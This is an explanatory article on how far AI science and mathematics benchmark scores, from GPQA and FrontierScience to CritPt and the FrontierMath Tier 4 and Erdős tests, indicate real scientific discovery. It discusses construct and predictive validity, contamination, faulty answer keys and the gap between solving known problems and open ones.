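# Benchmark scores and real scientific discoveries by AI

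## What benchmarks measure and what makes a discovery

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Science benchmarks consist of questions in physics, chemistry, biology or mathematics. Most of the systems tested on them today are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer in text. On some of these tests the best models now score above human specialists, and the companies that build them say that research is speeding up as a result. But a discovery, unlike a test answer, is something nobody knew before. Whether high scores are evidence that discoveries will follow depends first on what the tests contain.

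### How a science benchmark works

The most familiar science benchmark is probably GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search would not answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields scored 34%, with free use of the web and over half an hour on average, and that specialists in the right field scored 65%. Blind guessing gives 25%. Most published scores come from a subset called GPQA Diamond, 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-specialists got wrong.

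Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in a public collection of code for running AI tests, reproduces one of the questions. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must pick the energy difference that would let a physicist tell the two levels apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that uncertainty is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only the first option is larger. The model replies with a letter, a script checks it against the key, and the score is the share of answers that match.

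The score does not take a model's working into account. This is a limitation, because *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the little research on the matter has found that language models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Formatting errors can also lower the score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that a model gets no credit for a question if it fails to put its letter in the required form, so a badly formatted set of answers can score below chance.

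Open-answer tests are harder to build. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part test built at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Former olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote the Olympiad part, where each answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. One biology question describes human cells treated with a drug that blocks the enzyme topoisomerase I. The RNA from one gene is about 2,000 units long, but the gene's sequence suggests 2,300. When the researcher adds a second drug, trichostatin A, most of the RNA has the expected length. The model being tested must say what mainly drives this change in how the cells cut and join the RNA. The correct answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate", the speed at which the copying enzyme moves along the DNA. The first drug slows this enzyme, and the second loosens the packing of the DNA, which lets it move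 faster. A second language model, GPT-5, judges whether the answer given means the same as the correct one.

For the Research part, scientists with PhDs or working toward them wrote tasks that should take a researcher at least three to five hours. No single phrase could serve as the answer key, so each task has a ten-point marking scheme. In a chemistry task about modifying a ring-shaped dye molecule, for example, an answer earns one point for explaining a particular ring-forming reaction and how the size of the accompanying metal ion steers it, and half a point for mentioning only the reaction. GPT-5 again marks the answers, and seven points out of ten count as a success. In the first round of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part at its longest thinking setting. With less computing per question it scored 67.5% and 18%, so a benchmark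 score depends on the model's settings as well as the model. Wang and colleagues did not have people take the test, so nobody knows what a good chemist would score.

### Validity, saturation, contamination and Goodhart's law

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) recounts a failure of construct validity in which an image model appeared to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts success at a later, different task. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that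 make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

A test can accurately measure skill at graduate physics questions and still predict nothing about research. Benchmark developers seldom examine in depth either what their tests measure or what the scores predict. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

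A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA is the standard example. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark was released, and two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%, against an expert baseline of about 70%. A benchmark is contaminated when its answers, or close copies of them, are in a system's training data or in material the system can look up. Eriksson and colleagues report that in 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems posted on a coding-competition site before 5 September 2021, but none posted later. FrontierScience makes 160 of its more than 700 questions public and keeps the rest private, so that a gap between scores on the two sets could suggest contamination.

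Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. For example, developers tune models to do well on multiple-choice questions because so many benchmarks consist of them. Bean and colleagues describe how this can happen without anyone cheating, when a test becomes popular and researchers keep whichever methods raise the score on it. After enough rounds, the methods suit that test in particular.

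### Five questions about a discovery

Benchmark questions come with an answer key, but claimed discoveries don't. Whether a claimed discovery is correct is also only one of at least five questions people have about it. Any one of these questions can have a good answer while the others have bad answers or none.

1. Is it true?
2. Is it new?
3. Is it important?
4. Does anyone understand why it holds?
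5. Who or what produced it?

People establish truth differently in different fields. In mathematics, a proof establishes that a claim is true, and a computer can check the proof if someone writes it in a language such as Lean, whose proof checker accepts it only if every logical step follows. This check doesn't show whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. In chemistry or biology, someone has to run an experiment to test the claim.

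A result is new only if nobody has written it down before, which is hard to be certain of. An open problem is a question with no known published answer, but published answers sometimes get lost, so a problem can be considered open even though someone has already solved it.

*We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, points out that correct new results are easy to produce, a fact that people outside research tend to miss. Anyone can combine a few well-known facts into a statement that nobody has written down before. Finding one that matters is hard, and what researchers think matters depends partly on taste and fashion.

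The same commentary treats understanding as the real test of a machine, which should produce an idea that makes a human reader say "I get it now" and build on it. It contrasts this with systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, whose successes it calls essentially computational. That seems too strict as a definition of discovery, since many drugs were used before anyone knew how they worked, but the distinction is a fair reason to keep the fourth question separate from the first.

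Credit for a discovery used to depend mainly on who found the result first. With AI, it also depends on how much the system and the people each contributed. The system may be an agent, an AI model that plans and carries out many steps with tools such as code and search, while a person chose the problem and picked the one good output from many bad ones. To judge how much the system contributed, a reader needs to know how many attempts, including failures, were behind the reported success.

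The structure of benzene, discovered without AI, shows how much the answers can differ. In 1865 the German chemist August Kekulé proposed that its six carbon atoms form a ring. He later said that the idea came from a daydream of a snake with its tail in its mouth, and the RAND commentary cites this as the kind of conceptual leap that its author had not yet seen from a language model. The ring's importance was clear early, because it let chemists make sense of a large family of compounds, including many dyes. Chemists also had good indirect evidence that it was true, mainly from counting how many variants of each compound existed. Direct evidence came only in the late 1920s, when Kathleen Lonsdale used X-rays to show a flat hexagonal ring in a close relative of benzene. Kekulé's own formula, with its alternating single and double bonds, could not explain why the ring is so stable. That explanation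 required quantum mechanics, and Erich Hückel's account dates from 1931. Novelty and credit are still disputed, because the Austrian scientist Josef Loschmidt had drawn benzene as a circle in a booklet of 1861, and writers on the history of chemistry disagree about whether he meant a ring of atoms.

### From higher scores to faster science

The argument connecting benchmarks to discoveries is that a model that scores higher than the last one is better at science, so science will move faster. Each step rests on an assumption, but people usually make the argument too quickly to separate the steps.

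The first assumption is that a higher score means more ability. It fails if the answers leaked into the training data, if the developer tuned the model to the benchmark's format, or if one company gave its model more computing time than another did.

Calling the model "better at science" assumes that answering such questions either is a large part of science or reliably goes along with the rest of it. There is some evidence for the second assumption, since a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For benchmarks in different categories, it was still 0.68. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one underlying dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and that GPQA Diamond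 has the largest weight in it.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests with the same label, such as "reasoning" or "knowledge", agree with each other more than with tests that have different labels. Capability tests often did not, and in some cases tests with the same format agreed more than tests of the same supposed ability. If this is right, a rising score on a science benchmark is decent evidence that a model has improved in general but poor evidence that it has improved at science in particular, and a coding test might be nearly as informative about its scientific ability.

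The Epoch AI analysis gives two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the scores, so a developer who raises it gets improvement everywhere, presumably including research tasks that no benchmark covers. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and the scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Rising scores would then be no evidence of improvement at a skill nobody trained for. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds, but the analysis also found a second, weaker pattern. Anthropic's Claude models were strong at long tasks with tools and comparatively weak at advanced mathematics, which fits the company's priorities at the time. The analysis presents this as evidence for the contingent world, but only slight evidence, and it comes from models that have since been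 replaced.

The last step, from a model that is better at science to faster scientific progress, assumes that research is held back by a lack of the ability the model provides. If laboratories are mostly waiting for experiments, money or people, a model that answers questions better will change little. Some economists also hold that research was slowing down well before language models arrived, for separate reasons.

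### Early sign, or a reward for what is easy to check

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), which announced FrontierScience, argues that harder benchmarks are needed to "measure and forecast" how far models can accelerate research. OpenAI acknowledges that the most important benchmark is the novel discoveries AI helps to generate, and places FrontierScience "upstream" of those. On this view, a test is useful in the way a blood marker is in medicine, because it changes before the outcome that matters and anyone can measure it the same way. OpenAI also considers the gap between 77% and 25% informative, because it matches how scientists use the models, for structured reasoning under human direction. The company acknowledges that the test does not measure whether a model can come up with new hypotheses or work with real experiments.

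Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, bases his criticism of benchmarks on those omissions. He writes that benchmarks pose "questions we already know the answer to", while breakthroughs come from asking new questions and doubting what everyone believes. He thinks the field is building "very obedient students, not revolutionaries". According to VentureBeat, his targets include Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two of the hardest tests, so making the questions harder would not satisfy him. Wolf adds that, when he wrote, language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. Later results could make that claim outdated without affecting his argument about the tests.

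A second argument on this side is that training and benchmarks both favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI on the task, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks in their review relied at least partly on an exact match with a key. Wang and colleagues say that the Olympiad part of their benchmark leans toward physics and chemistry because questions with verifiable answers are easier to write in those fields. Scores would therefore rise fastest on easily checked tasks even if the rest of science stayed as hard for AI as before.

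That argument is strong against reading scores as a measure of science as a whole, but much weaker against expecting any discoveries, because some important results are easy to check once someone has them. The RAND commentary named pure mathematics as the most likely place for early success for this reason. The two camps disagree about predictive validity, which is whether skill at questions with an answer key carries over to questions without one. Correlations between tests cannot settle this, and neither can retrospective tests, which take their questions from published work whose answers somebody already knew. The evidence has to come from open problems and from prospective tests, in which the system commits to an answer before the result is known or published.

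## What science question tests miss and where they go wrong

### GPQA in late 2026

GPQA scores have risen slightly since GPT-5.2's 92%. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a table of independent test runs updated on 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview comes first with 95.45%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and xAI's Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The test has 198 questions, so the gap between first and third place is about one and a half questions. Twenty-six models scored above 90%, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on GPQA because the scores have saturated.

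Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions. LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark results, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed only nine questions, so if the estimate is right, it gave the expected answer to at least seven invalid ones. Lucky guesses or answers leaked into its training data could explain part of this. Some flaws may also leave the intended answer obvious.

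The test's worked examples show what kind of knowledge a model needs to get these scores. In one, 1 in 400 people has a cancer caused by a recessive gene variant, and the model must say what share of people carry the variant without getting the disease. Anyone who knows the standard formula can work out the answer, 38 in 400, in a few lines. In another, a chemist complains that "my compounds are on top of each other". The correct interpretation is that the compounds have similar polarities, so the chemist failed to separate them.

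These questions are fair, but their writers had already defined the problem, supplied every number and made sure that one of the four options was right. Researchers have to do most of that work themselves before they can calculate anything.

### Questions taken from research projects

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tried to write questions closer to real research. Their benchmark, the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, starts from research projects that specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics care about. The specialists divided these projects into 43 "scenarios", steps that recur in many projects, such as predicting the product of a reaction. They collected at least five questions for each scenario, for a total of 1,125. Where open databases existed, they used templates to turn entries into questions, and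 they wrote the rest by hand. A panel had to agree that each question was valid before it was included.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the new questions it scored 0.75 in materials science, 0.69 in biology and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics. No other model did much better in any of the four fields.

The averages hide much larger differences within a field. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy. It scored 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which shows the radio frequencies its atomic nuclei respond to in a strong magnetic field. These frequencies depend on the neighbouring atoms, so they narrow down what the molecule can be. The NMR score reflects how closely the proposed molecule resembles the real one, so GPT-5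 may have got fewer than 23% of the structures exactly right.

A project to make a new drug requires both planning the synthesis and checking that the flask contains the intended molecule. A model that does the first well but can't do the second will leave the chemist stuck at that step. A single chemistry score would not show this weakness, and Song and colleagues argue that the weakest step is often what blocks a discovery.

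The drop from 0.86 to between 0.60 and 0.75 is harder to interpret. Lucky guesses raise scores on GPQA, but many of the new questions are open-ended and can't be answered by guessing. Some scenarios also involve tasks that human experts can't do without software, such as inferring the electronic state of a metal compound from its structure alone. A model that fails at these tasks has not necessarily done worse than a chemist would.

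The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek tended to fail on the same questions. On four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals, all four models made the same mistake. A laboratory would gain little from taking a majority vote among several models on problems like these.

### Good answers and good projects

Song and colleagues also tested models on whole projects, so readers can check whether good answers lead to good research. In these projects, the model proposes candidates, such as molecules or equations, instead of answering a fixed list of questions. A program scores each candidate, and the best ones go back to the model, which uses them to make new proposals. The eight projects included designing proteins, choosing genes to edit and finding the equation behind a set of measurements. All of them ran on computers, and nobody made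 any of the molecules.

In some projects, the question scores were a good guide to how well the models did on the project itself. The models were weak on questions about condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, and most of them failed to beat a simple evolutionary search at finding the lowest-energy arrangement of many interacting magnets. They did well both on algebra questions and at recovering equations from data.

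Two chemistry-related projects were exceptions, with results that did not match the models' question scores. None of the models did well on questions about transition metal complexes, compounds in which other molecules surround a metal atom. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each needed fewer than 100 suggestions to find the complex with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts its electrons, among 1.37 million candidates. In retrosynthesis, the question scores were high, but the models often produced invalid molecules or reactions when they had to plan a whole route, and they did not beat older specialised software. The best language model on that project was GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5 and does not reason at length before answering.

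Song and colleagues conclude that a sense of which direction to search in can matter more than exact knowledge. That is plausible for the metal complexes, but the researchers already knew the highest value in the collection, so this was a retrospective test with instant feedback on every guess. Few laboratories can evaluate candidates that easily. Eight projects with about four models each are too few to measure precisely how well question scores predict success, but they are enough to show that a high score doesn't guarantee it and a low one doesn't rule it out.

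The models in the study are now old, and GPT-5 ranks 46th in the Vals AI table. Song and colleagues reported that extra reasoning had almost stopped helping, because moving GPT-5 from medium to high effort changed its biology score from 0.70 to 0.69 and its materials score from 0.74 to 0.75. This result and the 0.23 on NMR describe models of 2025, so it would be a mistake to cite either as a limit on models of late 2026.

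### Predictions and insight in EurekaBench

In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models and scored their explanations as well as their predictions. They worked with ten specialists to choose 26 research problems that people have only partly solved, ten of them in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics and the rest in plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry. Each task starts with an observation that puzzled the specialists. An AI agent then has four hours, one powerful graphics processor and up to 1,000 steps to run experiments, nearly always on a simulator. It can search the web, but the researchers blocked access to the studies behind each problem. They could not rule out that a model had seen those studies in training.

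At the end, the agent hands in a written explanation of the mechanism, a program that makes predictions from it and a log of its experiments. The scoring has three axes:

- **Scientific constraints.** Does the explanation respect the basic assumptions of the field? A failure on any of these sets the combined score for that problem to zero.
- **Predictive accuracy.** How well does the program predict data that the agent has not seen?
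- **Scientific insight.** How many of the specialists' questions can the explanation answer? There are 306 of these across the benchmark, each asking whether the mechanism explains or establishes some particular thing.

One of the plasma problems is about ARC, a design for a fusion power plant. ARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, which is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. The agent has to find out why two models of how heat and particles move through the plasma can give similar values for how well it holds its energy but predict power outputs that differ by a factor of two.

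A good explanation of a fusion plasma's power output starts with turbulence, which carries heat and particles outward. Different assumptions about the turbulence lead to different temperatures and densities at each distance from the centre. Fusion speeds up steeply as the plasma gets hotter and denser, so the same total energy can yield more power if more of it is concentrated near the centre. A program could predict the power accurately by fitting a curve to the simulator's output, without anyone learning this mechanism. Someone who understands the mechanism can ask what would happen in a larger reactor or with stronger magnets, and Geng and colleagues want to reward that kind of insight.

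Their specialists read the experiment logs for this problem and found that the agents had stopped investigating too early. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 identified that one result might come from a minimum value built into the simulation rather than from the plasma, but it did not lower that value to check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified how the plasma responded to changes in temperature and density, but it never investigated whether a different kind of turbulence would improve the reactor's performance.

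The overall results show the same weakness. These are four of the seven agents, with the human reference:

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems with a constraint failure | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 | 14.6% |
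| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 | 63.7% |

On these averages, the best agents are slightly behind human scientists in predictive accuracy, although Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that agents surpass them. The gap in insight is far larger. When the researchers compared pairs of agents on the same problem, the more accurate agent had the lower insight score about 40% of the time.

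### How reliably can anyone score insight?

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge whether an explanation supports each insight. Both are also among the seven agents tested. The judges can run the simulator to work out what follows from an agent's mechanism, so the agent's score may partly reflect the judges' reasoning. Geng and colleagues checked this by removing the judges' access to the simulator and counting only insights that the agent had stated and deliberately tested. Under these rules, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%.

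The specialists also thought some of the automated verdicts were too generous, although they reviewed only selected submissions and did not score every question. The fusion specialist thought Claude Fable 5.1's work on the ARC problem was better than the other submissions they had read, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. All of this suggests that the agents' insight scores are too high.

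Other features of the test also put the agents at a disadvantage. The human "score" is the current state of published research on each problem, and the people who did that research were not limited to four hours. The insight questions come partly from the same research, so the human answers are almost bound to fit them well. An agent gets no credit for finding something true and important that the questions don't cover. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is awkward in a test of discovery.

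Agents also do better when they know what the specialists are looking for. Showing Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance raised the insight part of its combined score by 15.8 percentage points on the ARC problem and 32.5 points on a problem about a worm's nervous system. Geng and colleagues reasonably object that a scientist who meets a puzzling observation has no such list, but the result suggests that some of the shortfall comes from choosing what to investigate rather than from the ability to investigate it.

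The direction of the gap between 42.4% and 69.7% is easier to believe than its size, because the specialists who read the logs found specific experiments that the agents should have run but didn't. The size depends too much on who wrote the questions and who judged the answers.

### Right answers marked wrong

Low scores can mislead too. In 2026 language models were helping to settle open questions in mathematics, and physicists who used them at work thought highly of them, yet the models did badly on several physics tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this mismatch in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* The team, mostly at Yale University, asked physicists to check the marking of six widely used tests.

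The team ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four of the tests, and physics PhD students then reviewed the 250 answers that had originally been marked wrong. In 143 cases, the question or its official answer was faulty. In another 95, the marking program had rejected a correct answer. Only 12 were real physics errors. Across all six tests, which the team audited in slightly different ways, 19 of the 308 rejected answers were real physics errors.

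A question from PHYBench, one of the six, shows how a marking program can fail. Three identical balls sit on a smooth surface with a rope around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. The model had to find the tension in the rope when each ball has weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the official answer, √6P/18. PHYBench gave it zero because it scores a formula by how closely its form matches the official one.

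Other questions had the wrong answer in the key or left out necessary information. One from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio of two quantities that can never be negative, but the official answer was −√2. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. A question from PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector without giving its speed or the distance.

Specialists wrote many of these questions, so expert authorship does little to prevent errors. The auditors found faults in 30 of the 50 questions that experts in condensed matter theory wrote for CMT-Benchmark. The mathematics test FrontierMath also contained errors. The panel that approved the Scientific Discovery Evaluation questions could have missed errors for the same reasons.

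The audit also has weaknesses. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.28% of 202 questions before the audit to 78.66% of 116 after it. That is about 96 correct answers before and 91 after, so the whole rise comes from removing 86 questions. Removing them is justified if they were faulty, but the higher score depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement that they were.

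Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers, and they disagreed on 56. Most of these disagreements were about whether the question or the marking program was at fault, which doesn't affect the count of the model's errors. In 22 cases, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. Even if all 22 were the model's errors, at most 34 of the 250 rejections would be real errors, so the main finding would still hold. However, the reviewers could see a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have influenced them. Also, nobody checked the answers that the original marking had accepted in these four tests, and some of those may have been wrong.

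### From 32% to 94.4% on CritPt

CritPt is a set of 70 research-level problems from many areas of physics. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reported that one model's score went from around 32% to 94.4%, but warned that the two scores are not directly comparable. Both the questions and the scoring rule were different.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measured the lower figure, 32.29%, which is GPT-5.6 Sol's average over five attempts at all 70 problems. The higher figure covers 54 problems. Ansari and colleagues could find suitable experts for only 56, and they dropped two of those because they saw no defensible way to repair them. They repaired 19 others, mostly by adding missing information. For example, one problem about a magnetic material omitted which of two common conventions it used, and the choice changes the energy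 by a factor of four.

The higher figure also uses the pass@4 rule, which counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts is right. This can make an unreliable model look excellent. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would average 50% with one attempt per problem. But it would fail all four attempts only one time in 16, so its expected pass@4 score would be about 94%.

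The fairer figure to compare with 32.29% is 87.50%, the average over four attempts on the 54 problems. Even if the model had failed all 16 omitted problems, it would have scored 67.5% on the full set of 70, about twice the original result, so the omissions cannot explain most of the difference. The repairs cannot explain most of it either, since GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82.59% on the 56 problems before anyone changed their wording.

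Most of the difference must come from how the two groups ran the test and marked the answers. CritPt's official solutions are not public, so the auditors worked out their own. Each problem had a single reviewer, who was allowed to use AI tools, and that reviewer's mistakes would be hard to catch. Anthropic's audit gives some independent support. After Anthropic corrected 31 of the problem statements, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4%. But Anthropic was testing its own model, with different corrections and a different judge.

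Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly leads GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA in the Vals AI table, but it averaged 54.63% on the corrected CritPt problems, 33 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may be because GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools and Gemini could not.

The remaining errors often came from not reading the question closely. In one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In another, it applied a centre-of-mass argument to the landing points of fragments from an exploding projectile, although the fragments could land at different times.

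A bad test can produce a low score even when the model is capable. The 32% score badly understated how well GPT-5.6 Sol solves well-posed physics problems, but 87.5% would be just as misleading as a measure of research ability. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, told The News International that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult, but that it is "not clear yet" whether it can run research from start to finish. His team also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had worked on open problems in mathematics, but the agents did not fully solve any of them.

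## FrontierMath and the open Erdős problems

Test scores and discoveries are easier to compare in mathematics than in most sciences, because nobody has to wait for an experiment. Epoch AI runs two tests that suit this comparison. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of very hard problems whose writers already know the answers, and FrontierMath Erdős consists of problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems.

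### Tier 4 and its faulty problems

FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes problems ranging from undergraduate level in the lowest tier to research level in Tier 4. The hardest can take a specialist several days. Each answer must be something a computer can check, often a whole number or a formula. A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a single answer, which earns one point or none.

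Tier 4 had 50 problems at its launch in July 2025, 48 of them private, and the best model scored about 5%. Later that year GPT-5 Pro solved six of the private problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In early 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The best score rose to 48% in May and 97.6% in September. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the only problem no AI system had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

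The last of these scores comes from a different set of problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), on 12 June it corrected 135 problems across all the tiers and removed 12, together 42% of the collection. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Two of those are public, so Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 non-public problems.

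Some errors were in the questions and others in the marking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one of each from January 2026. The first was in the marking program, and after regrading, Epoch AI credited GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 with solving the problem. The second was in a problem statement. Epoch AI corrected it and retested every model that had scored above 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the problem.

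Because 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, even a perfect mathematician would probably have scored far below 100% before June. The May score of 48% meant that the model had solved 23 of 48 problems. If none of those 23 was faulty, it had solved between 74% and 79% of the sound problems, depending on whether the two public ones were among the 19. Much of the apparent doubling between May and September could therefore come from the correction. The correction can't explain the rise since July 2025, because the 5% score then represented only two or three problems.

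Contamination may also have affected the scores, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, the opposite of what a leak would produce. This suggests that a leak didn't inflate GPT-5.4 Pro's score, but the comparison doesn't cover Astra.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

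Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems, some of them central to their fields and some barely noticed. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website, which listed 652 as open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom picked 68 conjectures from these, looking for the hardest and most interesting. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

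A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt at each problem, which ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours of work. It has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none of the problems. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours.

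One of the two, problem 126, concerns how many primes divide at least one of the sums made by adding n different positive whole numbers in pairs. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that this count must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Over several attempts, Astra found three different proofs, and the best one shows that the count grows at least as fast as the square root of n. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that raises the guaranteed minimum from about 14 primes to 1,000.

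Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and Astra solved three more problems. One was Erdős's problem 1, which he had posed by 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers, such as {3, 5, 6, 7}, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be. He conjectured that in a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing how to make the largest number smaller than any given fraction of 2ⁿ.

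| | Solved | Success rate | Computing cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run, as scored | 2 of 68 | 2.9% | about $20,000 | about $10,000 |
| Benchmark run, at actual spending | 3 of 68 | 4.4% | about $37,000 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | 5 of 68 | 7.4% | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |

The middle row exists because of a pricing mistake. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Unsuccessful attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. Astra also disproved problem 1 in that run, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom rightly left this result out of the score because it exceeded the spending limit.

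Astra's success rate varied widely between problems. It solved problem 126 in all four of its attempts and problem 74 in all six, one of which cost only $47. But it failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems, and most of the money went on problems it never solved. Its chance of solving a given problem can therefore be far above or below the 3% average.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many of these came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. The 25% is not comparable with the earlier 3%, because the outside solutions did not have to keep to Epoch AI's $300 limit.

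### Why 97.6% and 3% are compatible

Each Tier 4 problem is known to be solvable, usually in hours or days, because its writer solved it. Most of the Erdős problems had resisted mathematicians for decades, and there was no guarantee that anyone could solve them. AI systems had also been working through Bloom's website for months and had already solved the most accessible of the important problems. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of this calibre by August. If he had included those as solved, the score would still have been only 7% to 10%.

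Tier 4's standard is also lower, because a model gets full marks for the right number even if its argument is incomplete, whereas Lean accepts only a complete proof. Translating a proof into Lean can itself take a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library. Astra may have had good ideas that it could not formalise for $300, in which case the 3% understates its mathematical ability.

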